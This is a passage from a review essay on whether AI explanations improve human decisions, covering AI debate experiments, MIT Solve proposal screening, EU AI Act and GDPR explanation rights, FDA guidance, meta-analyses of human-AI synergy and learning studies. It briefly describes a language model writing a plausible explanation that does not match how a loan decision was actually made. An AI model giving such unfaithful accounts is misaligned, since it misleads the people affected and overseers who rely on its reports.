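Participants probably did much of the reading because the documents were easy to access. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which people answered questions with a language model's help and clicked on its linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues still found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources. Most people didn't read the sources, so the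 sources' reputation may explain part of this effect. The researchers had chosen sources with accurate information, and a model that cites a respectable page for a false claim could instead make people rely more on wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources to avoid this problem, but participants looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

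Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model's explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. This protects them only if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong, and it doesn't help when a wrong answer comes with a consistent explanation.

People can also learn in advance where an AI tends to fail. In *Explaining AI Weaknesses Improves Human-AI Performance in a Dynamic Control Task* (2025), Rieger and colleagues told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI helping them run a simulated process. Those participants did better than people who used the same AI without the warning, particularly when the AI made mistakes, and they trusted the AI no less after using it. The warning takes little time because people need it only once, and they then know which answers to check. However,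 designers can only warn about weaknesses they have already found, and a software update may make the warning out of date.

### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. The questions were about a story that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. Debaters could support their arguments with quotations, which software checked against the story. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. They also did better than judges who heard from a single AI assigned to argue for one answer, right or wrong.

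The judges had a lot to gain from the debate because they couldn't read the story themselves. Someone who already has the relevant facts may learn little from a debate. The verified quotations also gave the honest debater an advantage that isn't available when both sides are interpreting the same X-ray.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined claims on which people already have strong views. Human judges assessed statements about COVID-19 and were more accurate after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved the most, but sceptics also moved towards the accurate answer.

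Hearing both sides helps most when a single adviser would often be wrong and the opposing argument includes facts that the judge can check. If the AI is usually right, the second argument is usually for a wrong answer. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person picks the right side in 80% of debates, she would do better to accept the AI's answer. A debate also gives both sides equal space, which can make a settled question look open. Presenting evidence for and against each option avoids this if the display shows how strong each piece is, as it did in the house-price experiment. People will still be misled when the strongest evidence supports the wrong option.

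## Field experiments and legal duties to explain

Few researchers have tested AI explanations on the decisions organisations make in their ordinary work. In one field experiment, people screening proposals for a competition followed an AI more often when they could read its reasons. In another, employees of a fashion company followed a model less often when they could see how it worked. In both experiments, people seem to have made better decisions when they saw only the recommendations.

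### Screening health proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for social ventures. Its staff reject about half of the entries before outside judges see the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 of the 531 entries to the 2024 health challenge. Of these people, 72 were experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were "community screeners", who were students or recent graduates, most of them from a business course at the University of Washington.

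Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no recommendations, GPT-4's recommendations on five criteria, or the same recommendations with written reasons. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the reasons, which wasn't possible in the radiology experiment with GPT-4. People had two and a half minutes per entry. The reasons were around 200 words long, so someone reading 240 words a minute would spend a third of that time on them.

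Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of judgement, such as whether an entry was good enough for outside review. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
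| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The reasons increased agreement only on questions that people couldn't settle by looking up a fact (*p* = 0.006), and experts were no more resistant than students. However, the agreement rates imply that GPT-4 rejected only about 17 entries on matters of judgement, so a different set of proposals might have given a noticeably different result.

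### Did people choose better proposals?

Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show whether people chose well, and the researchers' account of how well they chose has changed. In 2024, Lane and colleagues framed the experiment around the promise of combining human judgement with AI, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute presented it as a demonstration that generative AI was a "game-changer" in evaluation. A version posted in April 2025 included a supplementary comparison based on outside judges' ratings. By those ratings, people who saw only the recommendations selected better entries than either people who saw no recommendations or people who also read the reasons.

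Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that people with AI outperformed people without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons didn't improve performance further, and may have led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

The newest version is less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decision quality, while written reasons made people comply more without improving their decisions. People who read the reasons followed more of GPT-4's wrong rejections, so they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the panel had four members, and people given reasons also let through fewer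 weak proposals.

Since April 2025, the researchers have consistently found that adding reasons to recommendations did not improve the quality people achieved. The 2025 conference version claimed that people given reasons did better than people given no recommendations, but this is less certain. The numbers of people and proposals haven't changed, so the different conclusions probably come from different ways of scoring quality. The outside judges' ratings and the panel's verdicts are both expert opinion, so they can't show which ventures went on to improve anyone's health.

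The best design for an organisation depends on which mistakes it can tolerate. Passing a weak proposal wastes some of a reviewer's time, but rejecting a good one may eliminate it from the competition. MIT Solve also had more entries than its staff could handle and wanted to reject over half of them. Screeners passed 68% of entries when they saw no recommendations, 62% when they saw recommendations alone and 57% when the recommendations came with reasons. An organisation with very few reviewers might accept losing some good ideas to get a shorter list.

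Lane and colleagues argue that people stopped checking because the reasons gave them a ready-made argument. Their mouse-tracking data only partly support this. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting an entry on a factual criterion, people who clicked around the screen more were more likely to overrule the model. But people chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed may have been looking for evidence to support their view.

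A small test of a nurse-scheduling prototype provides more direct evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. People liked the explanations, but didn't accept more advice or feel more confident when they had them.

The MIT Solve experiment used real proposals, but it resembled a laboratory study in other ways. More than two-thirds of the screeners were students or recent graduates who took part for course credit or a small payment, although Wright describes all 228 as experienced evaluators. Even people in the "no AI" condition could open an AI-written summary of each entry. Screeners also decided alone, whereas MIT Solve normally has two people judge each entry and discuss any disagreement. A second screener might catch a wrong rejection, unless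 both found the same reasons persuasive.

### Stocking a fashion company's stores

People can also misuse an explanation to find fault with good advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees of a large multinational fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. The researchers compared two models that performed about equally well, one whose workings employees could understand and one that was opaque. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it.

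To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these stocking decisions. They concluded that employees sometimes rejected the interpretable model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood the processes behind it. They call this overconfident troubleshooting. Suppose an interpretable model recommends sending 40 coats to a store. A planner can see that it relies heavily on last month's sales, which an opaque model would not show her. She might cut the order because last month was unusually cold, without knowing how often good sales follow a cold month.

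The interviews also suggested that uncertain employees may trust an opaque model more if respected colleagues have helped to develop and test it. Some of the opaque model's advantage may therefore have come from colleagues' support, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Two models can also perform equally well on average but recommend different quantities for a particular store. To avoid this difference, a fashion company could give all its planners the same model's recommendations and show only some of them the calculation, as in the apartment-price experiments.

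Despite these problems, the experiment tested employees who, unlike most online volunteers, had experience of the products and stores involved and colleagues whose opinions they valued. Explanations let them apply that experience, sometimes wrongly. At MIT Solve, people who read an argument for GPT-4's answer became less likely to overrule it. An organisation therefore can't assume from either experiment that explanations in general make people more compliant or more sceptical.

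### What EU law requires of high-risk AI

Lawmakers have reasons for requiring explanations besides making decisions more accurate. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to help explain its output. The article doesn't require a written reason with every recommendation.

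Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The systems must also enable these people to stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias. Adding persuasive reasons for the sake of transparency could therefore make oversight worse, as it seems to have done at MIT Solve. A warning about known weaknesses, like the one that helped people in the simulated control task, may do more to meet the aims of both articles.

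Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask whether an AI had ranked her application and what counted against her. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

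The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear because it is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But it covers only those systems, so people may not be able to use it in practice until the high-risk rules apply.

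### Explaining a decision so that someone can contest it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer couldn't afford it. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that assessment.

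The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions.

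A company can't avoid the duty simply by claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's right to know.

An explanation for someone contesting a decision has to be faithful to how the decision was made. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis may find a reason useful if she can check it, even if the AI reached its answer in another way. But a loan applicant needs to know what actually counted against her. Suppose a model rejects her because the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment, but a language model writes that her income is too low. She may spend months trying to earn more when she could have corrected the record. A plausible explanation that a language model writes afterwards therefore isn't an adequate substitute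 for an account of the procedure the lender used.

Even a correct counterfactual may leave out information that a loan applicant needs. If her data wrongly shows a missed payment, being told "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" lets her dispute it. "You would have got it with £10,000 more income" may be equally true of the model, but it wouldn't reveal the error. A lender that can choose between these explanations could pick the one least likely to produce a complaint. Her separate GDPR right to a copy of her data gives her some protection, because she may find the mistake there.

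The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply to a company that leaves the final decision to someone else. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will cover more cases in which a person takes part in the decision, so an organisation may have to explain AI advice even if an employee was free to reject it.

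### Clinical software that a doctor can review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain medical software from regulation as a medical device if it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding on a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The exemption does not give patients a right to an explanation.

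*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, describes how developers can meet the condition. It recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the information it uses, its logic and the evidence that it works. The software should also point out relevant gaps in a patient's data. The revision allows some programs to give only one recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate.

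Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exemption, so systems like those that read photographs or scans in the dermatology and radiology experiments would still be regulated as devices, however well they explained their answers.

The exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, but she may not do so. MIT Solve's screeners could read the complete application and still followed more of GPT-4's rejections when they could also read its reasons. The FDA's recommendations could help a careful doctor who has time to use them, but a hospital would need to measure how often its doctors correct the software's mistakes.

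### Judging an explanation by its purpose

Decision accuracy is a fair test of an explanation meant to help someone catch an AI's errors, but not of one meant to help an applicant challenge a refusal. The table lists possible tests for each rule.

| Rule | Who uses the information | What it is for | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the AI | Using the output appropriately | Do users know when the AI is likely to fail? |
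| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the AI | Catching and correcting errors | Do they overrule wrong output more often than right output? |
| AI Act, Article 86, and the GDPR | The person affected | Understanding and contesting a decision | Can people identify mistakes and get them corrected? |
| FDA guidance | The health professional | Reaching an independent judgement | Can doctors assess the recommendation from the patient's facts? |

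Explanations can also support accountability. An auditor who collects faithful explanations from thousands of loan decisions may find that a model penalises women, even if no single applicant could have shown this. In Chan's loan experiment, explanations led people to override a biased AI. A regulator investigating discrimination would count that in the explanations' favour, even if they might look like a failure when judged by profit alone.

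These other purposes don't justify an explanation that makes oversight worse. An organisation that relies on employees to catch an AI's mistakes needs evidence that they catch them when they see the explanation. But it doesn't have to show everyone the same material. A bank could give its loan officers only a recommendation and a warning about the model's known weaknesses, and give a rejected applicant a faithful account of the reasons when she needs it to contest the decision.

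## What the meta-analyses find

The results of experiments on explanations vary so much that a reader could find support for almost any view. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This can reveal a benefit too small for single studies to detect, but the average still reflects the flaws of those studies and their choice of tasks.

Researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 is a gap of five percentage points.

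### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles (XAI means explainable AI). Participants did classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan, and were scored on the share they got right. Haag included only studies that gave different kinds of support to different people, because someone who tries several kinds in turn may improve through practice.

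| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If accuracy varies by 10 points between people, AI with explanations improves accuracy by about five points over people working alone, but by only about one point over people using AI without explanations. That smaller gain is roughly one more right answer in every 110 decisions. Most of the benefit clearly comes from the AI's prediction, though subtracting one of the first two rows from the other wouldn't give its exact share because they draw on partly different studies.

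Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as failing to report how people were assigned to groups or dropping participants afterwards. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. The average effect is small with or without those four studies, at 0.09 and 0.07 respectively. Without them, however, the interval includes zero, so the benefit is no longer statistically significant.

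Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar cases and other examples 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was significantly different from zero, but this isn't a good reason to prefer them. The differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include 0.11.

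Haag suggests that a type of explanation may suit one task and not another, as cognitive fit theory predicts. That is plausible, but the analysis didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task. Its result would look much the same if no type of explanation helped much on any task.

An earlier, smaller meta-analysis reached a similar estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found only nine suitable articles. It estimated that adding explanations to AI predictions had an effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The two analyses share some articles, so their estimates agree partly because they draw on the same experiments.

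### How an average near zero can hide gains and harms

An average effect of 0.07 could mean that explanations help slightly everywhere, or that they help a lot in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study of the same kind, and it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10 points in accuracy between people, explanations in a new study could lower accuracy by about six points or raise it by about seven.

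If true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Schemmer and colleagues estimated, explanations would lower accuracy in about 40% of settings. This figure is very rough because they estimated the spread from only 11 comparisons.

Haag's larger collection gives less reason to expect such extremes. Chance explains only about half of the variation among its 68 comparisons of AI with and without explanations. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the share not explained by chance fell to 15% and the average effect was 0.10, so most of the remaining results are compatible with one small benefit. But many of the groups were small, which makes real differences between studies hard to detect, and the five unusual results may come from settings where explanations matter more.

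The gains from an explanation when the AI is right and the harms when it is wrong can also cancel within a single study, as they nearly did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The illustrative figures below show three explanations that would each have no effect on overall accuracy in a study where the AI is right 80% of the time. The task has two possible answers, and changes are in percentage points.

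| How people respond | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They trust the AI more | +5 | +20 | 0 | −5 |
| They trust the AI less | −5 | −20 | 0 | +5 |

A meta-analysis of accuracy would record all three as zero. A hospital would want to know which one it was buying, especially if accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one would only lead to another test. Haag's analysis doesn't show which, because its only outcome is the share of decisions that people got right.

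### Do people and AI do better together?

A person who gains from AI support may still do worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments gave 370 results, each comparing a person with AI support to the person alone and to the AI alone.

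People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes the researchers measured, an organisation would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

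| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI, so most of their corrections will probably be mistakes.

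The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. The supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) shows that the AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 results. If people had been stronger in half of them, a simple average of −0.54 and 0.46 would give −0.04, or almost no loss. The negative average is a reason for caution on tasks where the AI is already well ahead, but it doesn't mean that combining people with AI is generally a mistake.

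Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into both. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's. They recorded only whether an explanation was present, then compared results with and without one across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI. Haag compared groups within the same experiment. Both approaches found little benefit, which is more convincing than the result from Vaccaro and colleagues alone.

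### The feedback hypothesis

Berger and colleagues think this picture is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In the typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. A doctor who learns the outcome of each case might notice that the AI is often wrong when its explanation mentions a scar, but could otherwise miss this for years.

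To test the idea, Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and recorded which experiments had shown participants the right answer during the task. They then estimated synergy separately for results with and without this feedback.

| Results from experiments with explanations | Number of results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
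| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. We would expect this pattern if explanations help mainly by letting people learn when the AI is reliable.

The positive estimate still comes from comparing different studies. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, and only ten gave any. Only four of those ten included explanations, according to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint. The estimate therefore depends on very few research teams and their choice of tasks, and its interval includes zero.

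In one of the four papers, for example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback and found synergy in every condition, but they chose evenly matched people and AI, which made synergy much easier to achieve. Explanations brought no significant benefit in that experiment, so it can contribute to a positive average for "explanations with feedback" even if the explanations did nothing.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by adjusting, one at a time, for the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results didn't change. One feature was whether the person or the AI performed better alone, but not by how much, so adjusting for it may not remove the advantage of tasks on which the two were evenly matched.

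A later experiment by Marusich and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Explanations led people to accept more wrong predictions, even though they got feedback after every case. The feedback may have taught them little because the outcomes were hard to predict from the facts they had. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback works only when there is something to learn from it. In three studies for which they had data on each decision, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

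Hullman and colleagues' objection about missing odds is another reason to test feedback. To test directly whether explanations help more when people learn the outcomes, researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups that receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

### Newer results with generative AI

The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues stops in June 2023, before most experiments with large language models. They have since built a system in which AI agents find papers, extract the figures and update the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The collection contains 1,955 results from 420 papers.

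People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The loss found with older AI therefore persists with newer systems.

People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But the comparison is with people who had no AI, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation added. The AIs that gave explanations may also have been newer models or been used for different kinds of tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. They report no link between explanations and synergy.

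The automation adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. The disagreements about full papers arose when it couldn't open the text. Two AI systems can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a large independent check by people would be.

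### What the pooled studies leave out

None of these analyses estimates the effect of showing consequences. Haag searched for studies of explanations of an AI's output, and the other analyses treat "explanation" as a single category. The closest pooled evidence is the Cochrane review of patient decision aids, which measured different outcomes.

The analyses also contain little evidence about ordinary work. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 results in the 2024 collection came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 came from single-session studies.

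Open-ended tasks, such as writing or making images, are scarce too. Haag excluded them, and only 34 of the 370 results came from them. In those results, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone by 0.19, though the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Planning a patient's treatment is more like these tasks than like labelling a photograph, because the doctor has to come up with the options as well as choose between them.

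Most explanations written by language models are also missing from the estimates that isolate an explanation's effect. The three types that Haag compared don't include a written argument for an answer, which is what a doctor or manager using a chatbot in 2026 usually sees. *AutoAnalysis* covers language models, but chatbots often give reasons without being asked, so it can be hard to tell which answers came without an explanation. For now, the evidence on these explanations comes from individual experiments, such as those on used cars, skin photographs and law school questions, and their results differ too much for any one of them to represent the average.

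## Experiments on learning from AI support

Most of the experiments in the meta-analyses scored people while the AI was helping them. To measure whether people have become more skilled, researchers have to take the AI away and give them new cases.

These experiments also need a comparison group, because people improve with ordinary practice. Suppose two groups of trainees start by diagnosing 50% of cases correctly. During practice, the group with an AI gets 80% right and the group without one gets 55%. In a final test without AI, the first group scores 52% and the second 60%. The AI raised the first group's score by 25 points during practice. Both groups improved from where they started, but the first group scored eight points lower on the final test than they would have if they had practiced without AI.

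### Trying to teach from a diagnostic program's rules

William Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, gave medical students a case to diagnose and used MYCIN's rules to judge how they approached it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey attributed GUIDON's weakness in teaching to what those rules left out.

One MYCIN rule applied to patients with bacterial meningitis who were taking steroids. If the laboratory evidence was only circumstantial, MYCIN concluded that *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria might be the cause. A student could memorise this rule without learning that steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria normally found in the body cause an infection. She also wouldn't learn that steroids are one of several risk factors that suggest unusual organisms, or that doctors deliberately look for such factors to widen the list of possible causes. With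 that knowledge, she could reason about a patient whose immune system was weak for another reason.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also a poor guide for teaching. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the doctor who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. But it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. The rules did not show which orders were sensible and which were accidental, so GUIDON had no sound basis for telling a student that she had asked questions in the wrong order.

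In 1981, Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as *NEOMYCIN*, a version for teaching. They stored the strategy for diagnosis separately from the medical facts and added diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, which made the missing knowledge difficult to write down.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

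People can also learn without being taught, as when a junior doctor remembers a fact from a colleague's advice. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether AI advice leads to this kind of incidental learning. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions scattered through the session. A simulated AI sometimes helped with the second question. Participants answered the third alone, which tested whether they had learned the fact.

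For other facts, participants had no AI support. After answering the second question, they learned either only whether they were right, or also why. The table shows the improvement since the first question as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Help from the AI | Second question, with AI | Third question, after AI help | Third question, after "right" or "wrong" | Third question, after "right" or "wrong" with an explanation |
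|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 39% | 12% | 16% | 35% |
| Explanation only | 42% | 34% | 14% | 32% |

All three designs helped people answer the question at hand, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told whether their answers were right or wrong. Someone given only the explanation "avocados are a significant source of fat" still has to work out which meal to choose, but can skip that reasoning if the AI has already named the meal.

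People didn't learn when they had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing. This is surprising, because people did learn when they answered first and then got the same explanation as feedback. The difference can't be only that people who got feedback knew for certain whether they had been wrong, while the AI's recommendation might have been mistaken, because people who saw only the AI's explanation learned without any feedback.

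Gajos and Mamykina tested the three designs in separate experiments, so they didn't compare them directly. They repeated the third experiment with new volunteers and got similar results. Green arrows on the screen could also have affected the results, because they pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other designs.

The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation. They also measured only immediate learning, in sessions that typically lasted about six minutes. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more from the explanations alone than others did (39% against 26%), although the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback.

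### Explaining the likely mistake

Leaving out the recommendation may be impractical when a decision is urgent or the user knows little. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. They argue that people who expected a different answer want to know why the AI's choice is better than theirs, but that most explanations only list reasons for the AI's choice.

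The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and inactive, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The software produced an explanation in four steps:

1. A simulated AI chose an exercise. For Natalie it chose pilates.
2. A second model predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give. Buçinca and colleagues had trained it on the unaided choices of other laypeople. For Natalie it predicted resistance training.
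3. The software compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an exercise scientist's choices. For each feature *j*, it calculated *w*ⱼ × (*g*ⱼ for the AI's choice − *g*ⱼ for the likely choice), where *g*ⱼ is how well the exercise suits the person on that feature and *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight. A positive result favours the AI's choice, a negative one favours the likely choice, and the software dropped features with a result of zero.
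4. GPT-4 turned the remaining differences into sentences. It wrote that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility, and explained why.

The experiment had 628 participants. Each worked alone to choose exercises for five people, then had one kind of support while choosing for 14 people, then worked alone again for five more. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

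| Support during the middle 14 cases | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned more when the explanation drew a contrast with a predicted mistake than when it was one-sided (*p* = 0.02). They were about as accurate while they had the AI (56% against 58%), so they didn't have to make worse decisions to learn more. The gain was modest, less than half a question out of five, and Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether it lasted.

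It is less certain that the benefit came from predicting the mistake. Contrasts with a random exercise taught people little more than the one-sided explanation did, which suggests that the choice of alternative matters, but the difference between random and predicted alternatives could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The comparison with no AI may also make every kind of AI support look better than it was, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% in the groups with AI but describe no such rule for the group without it.

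The new explanations didn't help people resist the AI's mistakes. Participants accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrast was wrong too, so the screen showed people two wrong options to choose between. A system that can't detect its own errors could easily present the same kind of choice.

Participants who learned more didn't feel more competent. A company that asks users whether its software has made them better at their jobs may therefore get a misleading answer.

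### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

In the exercise experiment, the knowledge came from a human expert, but an AI that outperforms every expert might contain ideas that no person could have supplied. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

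AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, *z*⁺, with those along weaker continuations, *z*⁻. They then searched for a list of weights *v* that

minimises ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

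where ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping this total small leaves most weights at zero, so that *v* captures one idea and little else. A position with a high *v* · *z* contains a lot of whatever distinguished the better continuation, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate and checked whether it then found better moves in new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because internal patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

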